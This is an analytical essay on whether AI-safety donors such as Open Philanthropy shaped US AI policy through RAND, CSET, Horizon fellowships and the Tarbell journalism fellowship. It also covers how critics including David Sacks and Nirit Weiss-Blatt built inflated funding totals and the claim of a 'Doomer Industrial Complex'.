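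The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and is training and placing 35 more in 2026, its largest cohort yet, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*. A separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship sends experienced people to executive branch offices as quickly as possible. Horizon says that more than 90 percent of its former fellows have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Any influence the program has will therefore outlast the fellowships. Senate forms stop recording a private salary once the government starts paying the former fellow.

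Congress still depends on outside help. It closed the Office of Technology Assessment, its own source of scientific advice, in 1995. House offices lost more than 3,000 staff between 1979 and 2015, according to Brookings Institution figures cited by POGO. Zwetsloot told Politico that he hoped programs like his would one day be unnecessary. In June 2026, Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reported that aides were still being told to "do something on AI" without further guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has more than doubled its science team since 2019, to over 100 people.

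Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, sees privately paid technology fellows as broadly positive but asks why Congress doesn't hire experts itself. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology group, estimates that an equivalent of the old Office of Technology Assessment would cost close to $100 million. That is about ten times what donors gave Horizon in an average year from 2022 to 2024. Kosar says voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians are willing to ask for the money.

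## Did the funded think tanks write federal AI policy?

Nobody has produced a bill that a Horizon fellow wrote. Critics have more evidence about RAND, a nonprofit research organization that has advised the US government for about 75 years. In 2023 RAND accepted more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy. The same year, its staff gave the White House drafts of parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, which instructed federal agencies and did not need a vote in Congress. If donors bought federal AI policy anywhere, RAND is the most likely place to find evidence of it.

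### Matheny, Alstott and the grants

Jason Matheny spent years in government before becoming RAND's president. He listed some of his earlier jobs in *Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee (Matheny, 2023). He had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for the intelligence agencies, and had sat on the federal AI commission that Eric Schmidt chaired. In 2019 he became the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, then moved to RAND. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had also worked at IARPA and in two White House offices. Politico described both men as prominent effective altruists.

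In 2017, while at IARPA, Matheny told an effective altruism audience that government jobs offered "a lot of low-hanging fruit" and that even fairly junior officials could "wield incredible influence". He also recommended working for contractors and think tanks. In September 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee* quoted an unnamed former Defense Department official who said Matheny had since carried out the whole plan. RAND's spokesperson responded that Matheny simply wants talented young people to enter public service.

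Critics can fairly cite the speech as evidence that Matheny wanted effective altruists to influence government from inside and outside. But he gave it before Open Philanthropy had funded either of the think tanks he later led, so the grants can't be the source of these views.

Published totals for RAND's grants differ because they count different grants. Politico's figure combined $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI with $10 million that May for biosecurity. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, later wrote that RAND had received $16 million, which was the April grant plus $10.5 million for emerging technology. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) dates the $10.5 million grant to October 2023, the month Biden signed his executive order on AI. The three grants total $26 million. Open Philanthropy also lists a $14 million biosecurity grant, which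 may be the May grant after an increase.

Matheny could spend all this money at his own discretion. He put the April gift into a technology policy training program and a research fund for questions that policymakers face. Open Philanthropy, which knew his views, cited his record at IARPA, CSET and the White House as a reason for the gift. The October gift came too late to pay for much work on the order. Matheny divided it among the training program, RAND's graduate school, a China research center and the research fund.

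RAND continued to receive funding after the order. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a later $6 million for the center that Alstott directed, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025. RAND does not depend on Open Philanthropy the way CSET did, since it also runs four research centers for the federal government.

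### The licensing proposal

On April 19, 2023, the day Matheny testified to the Senate subcommittee, Alstott emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. He attached a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, meant to "constrain the proliferation" of powerful systems. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties and that it was "not a RAND report." He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet.

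Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesman, confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it wasn't finished. That is a common reason not to publish a draft, although 40 staffers is a large audience for one. Hiday also said that RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

The email is the clearest example on record of someone at a funded think tank promoting a particular law. It is weaker evidence that the donor was behind the plan, because Open Philanthropy's first gift to RAND was also in April, and Alstott had probably been working on the proposal before the money arrived. Matheny later recommended licensing too, to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post.

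Sam Altman of OpenAI had also urged Congress to license AI developers, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley put the idea in their framework that September. After Alstott testified on September 19, Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said that Alstott and other witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Congress has not passed a licensing law.

### What RAND gave the White House

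In December 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had played a key role in the executive order. He had obtained a recording of an internal RAND meeting at which employees voiced concern about the organization's AI work. Some of them worried that RAND had become a way to put effective altruist ideas into policy, according to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), an interview with Bordelon in Politico's technology newsletter.

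Cruz set out the main findings in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had said that RAND helped the White House draft it. Bordelon had found that Alstott and other RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, which covers safety and security, but a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

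RAND gave an even narrower account in 2025, when its spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise when policymakers asked for it. This does not quite contradict Matheny's 2023 statement, which was about RAND rather than his own role. But a reader who saw only the 2025 statement would not guess that RAND employees had written draft text.

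An AI researcher told Politico, in remarks quoted by the opinion site Liberty Nation, that a think tank is a "technical assistance operation" if it helps officials draft their own priorities and an "influence operation" if it is the first to recommend the key provisions. By its own account, RAND did some of both, making initial recommendations and also answering requests. Officials often ask outside experts what to do before they ask how to write it down, so it is hard to tell the two apart without seeing the correspondence.

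Bordelon himself told Schreckinger that it was not necessarily unusual for former White House staff at a think tank to stay close to the White House. He was more concerned about their ties to a movement with links to the leading AI companies. In September 2023, for example, Matheny joined a trust that oversees Anthropic.

### Section 4 and RAND's six recommendations

In Section 4, Biden told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that build, or plan to build, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, or evade human control. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations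 and computing power.

Until the department wrote its own definition, the rules covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industry and national defense.

Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate six weeks earlier. The left column below comes from Alstott (2023), *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, and the right column comes from the order in the Federal Register (2023).

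| What Alstott recommended | What Biden ordered in Section 4 |
|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters should report them, secure them and check who is using them for very large jobs | Owners report their clusters. The Commerce Department proposes rules for identifying foreign customers of US cloud companies |
| Developers should protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from theft | Developers above the same threshold report what protection they have, with no required level |
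| Independent assessors should test these models, and the government could hold back unsafe ones | Developers report the results of their own tests. The government gets no power to hold back a model |
| Companies and agencies should have a legal safe harbor for sharing safety problems | No safe harbor. The closest match is an advisory board at the Department of Homeland Security |
| Gene-synthesis companies should have to check who their customers are | A framework encourages such checks, and researchers with federal grants must buy from companies that follow it |
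| Gene-synthesis companies should have to screen orders above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework covers screening, with no set length |

Five of the six subjects appear in Section 4, so Cruz had noticed a real resemblance. But "captures" is too strong, because the order was weaker on almost every point. Alstott had compared his proposed independent assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Biden's order asked companies only for reports, and a company that reported alarming test results could still release its model.

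Even the rule on computing clusters was looser than the one Alstott had suggested, which would have covered clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips. The order covered clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of 10,000 chips would have qualified only if each chip could do 10¹⁶ operations a second, and no Nvidia chip on sale in 2023 was that fast.

Legal limits may explain part of the gap. A president can use existing powers to demand information from companies, but a licensing system would probably have needed a new law. RAND's staff might have written exactly what they wanted within those limits. Still, the order did not include licensing, the policy that critics feared most from this network.

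The best sign of RAND's influence on the details is the number 10²⁶, which appears in both texts. Alstott told senators that the threshold was several times higher than the computing used for any earlier system. If RAND drafted that part of Section 4, the number may well have come from RAND. Alstott could also have been repeating a figure that White House officials were already discussing. Or RAND and the White House may both have wanted a round number just above the computing used for existing models, and there were few to choose from. The early drafts would show which explanation is right.

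The gene synthesis screening framework is weaker evidence that think tanks wrote the policy. Biden told his science office to draw on existing government guidance for it, so officials had been working on the problem before Alstott testified.

Cruz is less careful in the rest of his letter. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, when its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also tied the order to an alleged campaign to censor Americans, citing RAND's contracts with the Department of Homeland Security for research on misinformation. Those contracts show that RAND studied misinformation, but not that it helped remove anyone's posts.

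In his first and most useful question, Cruz asked RAND to explain in detail its part in drafting the order. He gave Matheny two weeks to answer.

### Georgetown and the Center for a New American Security

CSET got almost all of its money from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Tessa Baker, a CSET spokesperson, told Politico that the center keeps "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasize the harms AI is already doing. Her first point may be true, but it doesn't answer the critics, because a center free to choose its projects will still hire people who care about the subjects it was set up to study.

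The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense policy think tank, is a less extreme case. It received several Open Philanthropy grants to study the dangers of advanced AI. One in 2020 went specifically to the work of Paul Scharre, who has since argued for licensing. CNAS spokesperson Alexa Whaley said the think tank takes no institutional positions and accepts money from many sources for purposes that fit its mission. So Scharre's support for licensing is his own position, but that doesn't show whether the grant influenced it. Politico didn't report his views on licensing before 2020, which would have been the obvious comparison.

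These think tanks also hosted Horizon fellows, so the same donor sometimes paid for both the institution and the people in it.

CSET's most direct connection to the White House was through its staff. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny, after leaving CSET for the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan, who directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help shape the administration's AI policy. Matheny borrowed him from Georgetown under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

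Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. The public therefore paid for his work in the White House, unlike that of Horizon's fellows.

Buchanan told the Examiner that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff" and had followed all legal and ethics rules. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The records the paper described do not contradict him. The Examiner warned that his ties to CSET do not prove that its donors dictated his opinions.

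The Examiner's example of Moskovitz's influence was the export controls on advanced chips, which Buchanan helped design and Anthropic later asked the Trump administration to keep. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in early 2021, when it was a few months old and around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the government. Anthropic's later support for the controls is poor evidence that anyone adopted them to benefit the company, especially since hawks in both parties also wanted them.

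CSET is still a better example than the RAND grants of what donors' money can do. Matheny had a government career before CSET, and Buchanan had a Georgetown professorship to return to. But without Open Philanthropy, the center where they worked together before entering the White House might not have existed.

### Would the officials have wanted these rules anyway?

Biden had several reasons to issue an order on AI that had nothing to do with RAND. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in the Associated Press article *Biden signing new AI order* that he had told his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, to move faster than government normally does. He thought Washington had acted too late on social media. He discussed AI at two cabinet meetings and two meetings of his science advisers, and he saw fake images of himself and his dog. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said that watching a *Mission: Impossible*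 film with a rogue AI as its villain over a weekend had given the president more to worry about.

Barack Obama was also involved, speaking to AI executives, advocates and academics to inform the White House's approach, according to ABC News' *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*. A White House official said Biden took part at every stage of the drafting. White House officials had an interest in saying so, but the calendar of meetings is consistent with the claim.

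The order also reached far beyond RAND's subjects, so the claim that RAND wrote Biden's AI policy is incomplete at best. The order covered privacy, civil rights, consumer protection and workers, and Biden personally gave priority to labels for AI-generated images and sound, which were not among Alstott's six points. Labor and civil rights groups had pressed the White House hard, and the American Civil Liberties Union met with officials about holding "tech billionaires accountable". A year later the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported more than a hundred completed actions under the order.

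All of this explains why there was an order, but not why it included Section 4. A president worried about voice cloning would not necessarily ask for reports on 10²⁶-operation training runs. RAND's influence is much more plausible here, and the main competing explanation is the companies' influence. The White House had already persuaded leading AI developers to make voluntary safety commitments, and the order built on them. Requiring the companies to report their safety tests was a fairly small next step, which officials might have taken without Alstott, though probably with different thresholds and details.

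It is harder to show that Open Philanthropy's money made a difference. Alstott had worked in the two White House offices most concerned with technology and security, and his former colleagues could have called him wherever he worked. The grants could have changed the order only by providing time, colleagues or research that RAND's staff would otherwise have lacked. That is quite possible, since one purpose of the April gift was to produce information for policymakers. But Cruz's letter does not connect any grant to the people who worked on the drafts or the hours they spent.

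Bordelon's broader argument, which doesn't depend on any one document, is that the funding discourages dissent. He told Schreckinger that Open Philanthropy usually attaches few conditions beyond the area it wants people to study, and that think tanks find the money hard to refuse. In his account, experts who doubt the existential risk then hesitate to say so publicly, and officials hear the same advice from everyone. The RAND employees fit this account, because their doubts reached the public through a leaked recording. The argument is hard to test, since both silence and complaint can seem to support it. But several of the critics Politico quoted, including one who had worked in the Biden White House, spoke on the record.

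Congress didn't simply repeat the network's advice either. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, describes a letter that the House Science Committee's senior Republicans and Democrats sent in December 2023 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the new US AI Safety Institute. The letter concerned how the agency would fund outside research on AI safety. The committee had a Horizon fellow on its staff that autumn.

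### After January 2025

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he ordered his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025).

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), to make the reports routine. Developers would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The regulation was still a proposal when Trump took office. Even if donors' money did secure Section 4, the section lasted less than 15 months.

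Some of the same ideas then came back without the people critics had blamed for them. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model proved so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the White House began to consider checking advanced models before release. Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that the renamed AI Safety Institute had agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said that companies should release models only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Alstott had made a similar comparison with rocket launches.

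Trump's officials had little sympathy for the AI safety network and had dismissed the institute's new director, a former Anthropic employee, after a few days in the job. Their change of mind is therefore decent evidence that officials can come to support pre-release testing because of what AI systems can do, with no donor involved. It isn't conclusive, because they inherited the testing institute from Biden, and the people who helped design Biden's policy may have made the idea familiar.

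The order Trump signed on June 2, 2026, was softer than Biden's in one respect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it asks but does not require companies to give the government 30 days of access to a new model before they share it with other trusted partners. It also forbids agencies to require licenses for AI products. Defense One (2026) reported that an earlier outline had asked for 90 days and that the White House had dropped a stricter version two weeks before the signing, after industry complained of overregulation. The RAND story lacks this kind of evidence, which includes a first draft, an outside objection and a changed text.

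Within two weeks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took its Mythos and Fable models offline. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), the controls in effect created a licensing regime that could spread to other AI companies. Biden's Section 4 had not given the government the power to take a model off the market.

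## How did opponents of AI regulation take up the story?

Gebru and the academics Politico quoted in 2023 thought billionaires were drawing attention away from the harms AI was already doing, and wanted lawmakers to deal with those harms. By late 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's "AI czar", was naming the same donors to argue for as little regulation as possible. Much of his evidence came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic.

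### Half a billion dollars

In December 2023 Weiss-Blatt published *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* on the technology news site Techdirt. She argued that talk of human extinction had spread that year from the press to politicians because a well-funded network was pushing it. Effective altruist organizations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the smaller Long-Term Future Fund. She took the figures from the organizations' websites and public databases of donations.

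Weiss-Blatt left out grants for work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation, so her total covers AI safety in a fairly narrow sense. The total is believable, since Open Philanthropy alone had granted $330 million by 2023. But it counts different things from the "nearly half a billion" that Tiku had reported five months earlier, though readers could easily take it as confirmation of that figure. Tiku's figure covered Open Philanthropy alone, and almost half of it went to building up effective altruism.

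Weiss-Blatt's figures for individual groups are less reliable. She wrote that Musk had provided nearly 90 percent of the Future of Life Institute's funds. That might be true of one year's accounts, but it can't be true of the institute's whole history, because Musk gave $10 million and Buterin's cryptocurrency later brought in about $500 million. Reuters had corrected a similar claim that spring.

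Weiss-Blatt cited the same press reports about Sunak and Biden's executive order as the ethics scholars' supporters did, but she mainly objected to the rules that safety groups wanted, such as licensing, limits on AI models that anyone can download, and criminal liability for developers. Readers who agreed with her would want fewer AI laws, rather than the different laws that Gebru's argument would lead them to support.

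In a later Techdirt essay, *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt accused the movement's founders of planning from the start to use global poverty to attract people and then persuade them to worry about AI. She relied on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman and on dozens of old forum posts, some of which are damaging. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that he valued the rest of effective altruism mainly for bringing more people to "the actual plot". In 2011 another influential member had told a high-school student that a career-advice group was right to talk publicly about lives saved and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk".

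The posts show that several influential people thought AI would put newcomers off and wanted to keep fairly quiet about it. They are weaker evidence of a plan to deceive, because the members were writing on open forums, where others complained about the same gap between public and private priorities, and a 2019 guide warned organizers against a "bait and switch". The spending is also hard to reconcile with the accusation that global health was bait, since by late 2022 Open Philanthropy had given nearly three times as much to global health as to AI risk.

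Weiss-Blatt partly answers this by quoting Oliver Habryka, who has helped choose grants for two of the funds in her total. He said his main reason for not focusing entirely on the long term was the movement's "implicit promises" to outsiders. She took this as concern about image, but it could equally be a wish to keep the promises. Neither of her Techdirt articles names a funder for her research.

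### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In one week of October 2025, Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, both questioned the motives of AI safety groups, according to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025). Sacks wrote that Anthropic had positioned itself as "a foe of the Trump administration". Kwon explained why OpenAI had sent subpoenas (legal orders for documents or testimony) to nonprofits such as Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk in his lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit mission. Kwon found it suspicious that several groups had objected to OpenAI's restructuring at around the same time.

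The following month, Sacks made his best-known accusation, claiming in a post on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. Eva Roytburg reported the claim for Fortune in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). Sacks pointed to Weiss-Blatt's map of hundreds of research groups, nonprofits and blogs. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and put the total at more than $1 billion. She saw the field as a "top down" movement rather than a grassroots one.

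An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune that AI had "enormous potential" as well as unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Matthew Adelstein, a college student with a popular newsletter on effective altruism, said that the groups on the map used similar language but did not necessarily coordinate. He added that AI developers themselves took the risk seriously, and that it could not be dismissed just because some wealthy people agreed.

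Adelstein is right about the last point, because who funds a warning doesn't affect whether it is true. He is less convincing about coordination. Groups that depend on the same donor can end up with similar priorities without talking to each other, and Coefficient Giving, which Open Philanthropy renamed itself that month, supplied about 72 percent of the field's listed philanthropic funding in 2025. But Sacks accused the donors of changing what the American public thinks, which is a much bigger charge than shaping a research field.

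Sacks had founded a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, and at the end of November the New York Times reported on conflicts between his business interests and his government job. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley Ghouls Melt Down Over Report on David Sacks Business Conflicts* describes prominent technology executives rushing to defend him. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called him "a credit to our nation", and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, called the report "almost strategic sabotage".

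### What do the totals add together?

Critics' totals for the donors' spending have grown about twelvefold since 2023. The field grew quickly, but much of the increase in the totals comes from counting different kinds of money.

| Total | What it adds together | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million (2023) | Published grants from Open Philanthropy and a few smaller funds | Leaves out some donors, including Buterin |
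| Over $1 billion (cited in 2025) | The same grants, plus $665 million for the Future of Life Institute | Treats money that an institute received as money spent |
| $2.879 billion (October 2026) | Grants and projected grants, about 71 percent of them from Coefficient Giving | Includes money that nobody has paid yet |
| $5.9 billion "spent" (2026) | Spending by a network of donors with Coefficient at its center | Very probably includes causes unrelated to AI |
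| $37.8 billion "pledged" (2026) | Donors' public promises | No sign that the promises are specifically for AI |

In a post on X, Weiss-Blatt explained that neither her own summary, which totaled roughly half a billion dollars, nor another, which had reached $883 million, included the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. Adding it raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Most of the $665 million was Buterin's gift, and with his own lower figure of about $500 million, the first total is still $1 billion.

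The headline figure holds up, but Fortune was wrong to say that donors had "poured" a billion dollars into studying or reducing the risk. About half of that sum went into the reserves of one institute, which gave away only a small part of it in 2025.

The map of October 2026 is more careful, because its compilers left out $868 million that they considered uncertain. Its main complication is that the total includes projected grants. Coefficient's 71 percent comes to about $2 billion. Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million by 2023, and adding the $409 million from 2025 and the $1 billion planned for 2026 gives $1.74 billion, which leaves a plausible $300 million or so for 2024. Without the plans for 2026, the sum would be far below $2 billion. The total is therefore a fair estimate of what donors have given and intend to give, but not of money already spent.

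The Bull Moose Project's figure of $5.9 billion for AI is much harder to defend. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion in its entire history, according to Smith, and it is a major funder of global health and animal welfare. Manifund's database, which is not limited to AI, had reached only $3.5 billion by November 2026. Bull Moose could have reached $5.9 billion by counting bed nets and vaccines, or other people's political and charitable giving. Either way, most of the money was probably not for AI safety.

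Bull Moose's own numbers support the same conclusion. According to the New York Post story that Pixel Envy quotes, the network had given more than $611 million to political candidates, "dark money" groups (which spend on politics without naming their donors) and AI safety organizations. That appears to be part of the $5.9 billion, and if so, it is about a tenth of the total. The Post also reported that 99.8 percent of the candidates were Democrats. This is a share of candidates rather than dollars, so it doesn't show how the money was split between the parties or how much of the $611 million went to candidates.

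The $37.8 billion is no better as a measure of AI funding, because very rich people often promise to give away most of their wealth without saying what it is for. Anthropic's co-founders, for example, have promised 80 percent of their equity, and nobody knows how much of that will go to AI safety.

Pixel Envy also looked at who was making the accusation. The Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute. Trump gave the institute $1 million, and his former chief of staff oversees it. The Post's article quoted Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, but did not mention who pays for the group. Build American AI belongs to the network of Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. The group's contractors offered influencers deals such as $5,000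 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI.

### Donors' money in the newsroom

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters' salaries while they work in other organizations' newsrooms. Its largest donor was Open Philanthropy. The center is therefore the most direct link between the donors and what the public reads about AI, and the donors' critics have examined it closely.

The fullest review of Tarbell, a media fellowship, is the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell had placed fellows at Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian, NBC News, the Verge, the Los Angeles Times and other outlets, and had grown from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Its funders included the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had each given between $100,000 and $1 million. The Examiner read the 2025 fellows'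 articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics.

The subjects that worried the Examiner included chatbots that encourage self-harm or eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models, insecure personal data and the electricity that data centers use. Most of these are AI ethics subjects, and Gebru had accused the same donors of neglecting this kind of harm. Any donor who wanted reporters to concentrate on extinction had little success.

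The Examiner also did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat. Negative stories are common in all kinds of journalism, and the Examiner noted that they attract more readers. Showing that Tarbell's money changed the coverage would require evidence that its fellows wrote more critically than their colleagues at the same outlets, or more critically than they had before joining.

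Tarbell has safeguards against interference. It says neither it nor its donors have any editorial control, and that it picks fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". The host newsroom edits and fact-checks fellows' work as it would anyone else's. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told the Examiner that fellows and newsrooms had "complete autonomy". The hardest test of these safeguards came when the fellow at NBC News reported accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its critics, including the Future of Life Institute. NBC told its readers that the institute helped fund Tarbell, which paid the reporter.

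That disclosure was the right response, though giving the story to someone else would have been simpler. Such safeguards also don't affect how many reporters cover AI. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. Newsrooms short of money may well cover AI more than they otherwise would because someone else is paying, much as Senate offices with a Horizon fellow had more staff for the subjects Horizon's donors cared about.

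Other critics were much less measured. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* called the program a "fear factory". The $7,600 is probably the program's costs divided by the number of stories, in which case any newspaper could calculate a similar figure from its payroll. In remarks quoted on the website Rude Vulture, Sacks said Buterin's gift had left a "Doomer think tank" with a "$600 million war chest" that it was using for journalism fellowships. The Future of Life Institute's grant to Tarbell was at most $1 million, or about a sixth of one percent of that. Sacks also said that the institute had come by the money "by this almost accident", which weakens the suggestion of a plot.

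### Did donors make the public distrust AI?

Sacks's main evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways that could explain the gap, including how freely reporters can write about a technology's failures. To show that donors were responsible, he would need evidence that American opinion became more negative as their money arrived, or that people in similar countries without such donors trust AI more. Weiss-Blatt's map doesn't provide this evidence because it covers only organizations and grants.

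A better test is to look at what people fear. If the donors had created the fear, people would probably worry mostly about extinction, as most of the donors do. Adelstein told Fortune that people instead worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs.

Survey evidence mostly supports him. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a study of 3,467 British adults in which extinction was the AI fear least likely to move people to act, with a score of 14 out of 100. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who thinks the public's fears are exaggerated, has described similar tests. According to gu-log's blog summary of his argument, *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026), the extinction message failed, while messages about AI in warfare, environmental damage, job losses and children's safety worked.

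These studies measured which messages motivate people, and someone can believe in a danger without wanting to protest about it. Ng also draws a more worrying conclusion, that the campaigners learned from the tests which fears work and now promote those instead. If he is right, donors could be funding the spread of fears that have nothing to do with extinction.

The first half of this has some support. Safety groups do test their messages, and Weiss-Blatt has written about how they compare responses by party, age and education. They also consider how many people their messages reach. *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*, from the start-up newsletter TWiST Ticker, took its headline from Sacks's phrase and summarized a Washington Post investigation by Tiku into how three groups, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation, worked with influencers to spread warnings.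 But the campaigns that reporters have documented warned about superintelligent AI threatening humanity, the message that did worst in the tests, and not about jobs.

Ng's own examples don't involve the donors either. In *How anti AI propaganda hurts the public*, he complains that employers who overhired during the pandemic now blame AI for their layoffs, which makes people more afraid for their jobs than they should be. If he is right, companies are partly responsible for the fear, for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

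The industry's experience also gives reason to doubt that money can easily set public opinion on AI. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Sledge found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that the industry's super PACs had to change tactics because voters in both parties were hostile to AI.

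Fear of extinction did spread in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher formerly of OpenAI, announced his resignation in a thread on X that drew more than 170 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe, often at 10 or 20 percent. Polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that public attention to AI grew more in a week than in the previous year.

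The earlier surveys may therefore understate how many people worry about extinction now. But a warning from inside a company that builds AI caused the change, after donor-funded groups had said similar things to a much smaller audience for more than a decade. The donors probably helped make the idea respectable, and groups they fund were ready with interviews and proposals. These contributions fall far short of creating the distrust, most of which is about things other than extinction.

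### The argument within the political right

Sacks did not speak for all conservatives. In 2025 Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, opposed a plan in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, because it would undo a child-protection law she had just helped pass. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* also quotes a leading figure in Trump's movement who called the AI industry's work one of "the most blasphemous endeavors". The article appeared in Transformer, which the Tarbell Center publishes, but Paxton's reasons were her own and had nothing to do with extinction.

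People who agreed with Sacks had to explain why conservatives were joining the other side. One answer was that effective altruists had tricked them. The right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck had signed the founding document of a group called Humans First. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* described the group as a "censorship vehicle" for the effective altruist left, and Sacks promoted the accusation on X.

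The charge has some merit. Oliver Zhang, one of the two people who incorporated Humans First, co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which by Weiss-Blatt's calculation got more than 90 percent of its funds from Open Philanthropy. Conservatives who joined could reasonably want to know this. But a founder's background doesn't make the members' opinions fake. Paxton's case shows that some Republicans had reached similar views through their own legislation.

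Other conservative writers had a moral objection to effective altruism that would apply even if its donors spent nothing on politics, so grant records can't settle it. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) argued that people rightly love their own children more than strangers, and that effective altruists treat this as a defect. A second essay two weeks later, *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), warned that AI companies' staff would soon have well over $100 billion for philanthropy.

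In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, compares AI safety with the tracking of disinformation on social media, which many conservatives regard as censorship. One of its examples is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The foundation objects that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. In 2023, the complaint about RAND had been that its money came from a billionaire.

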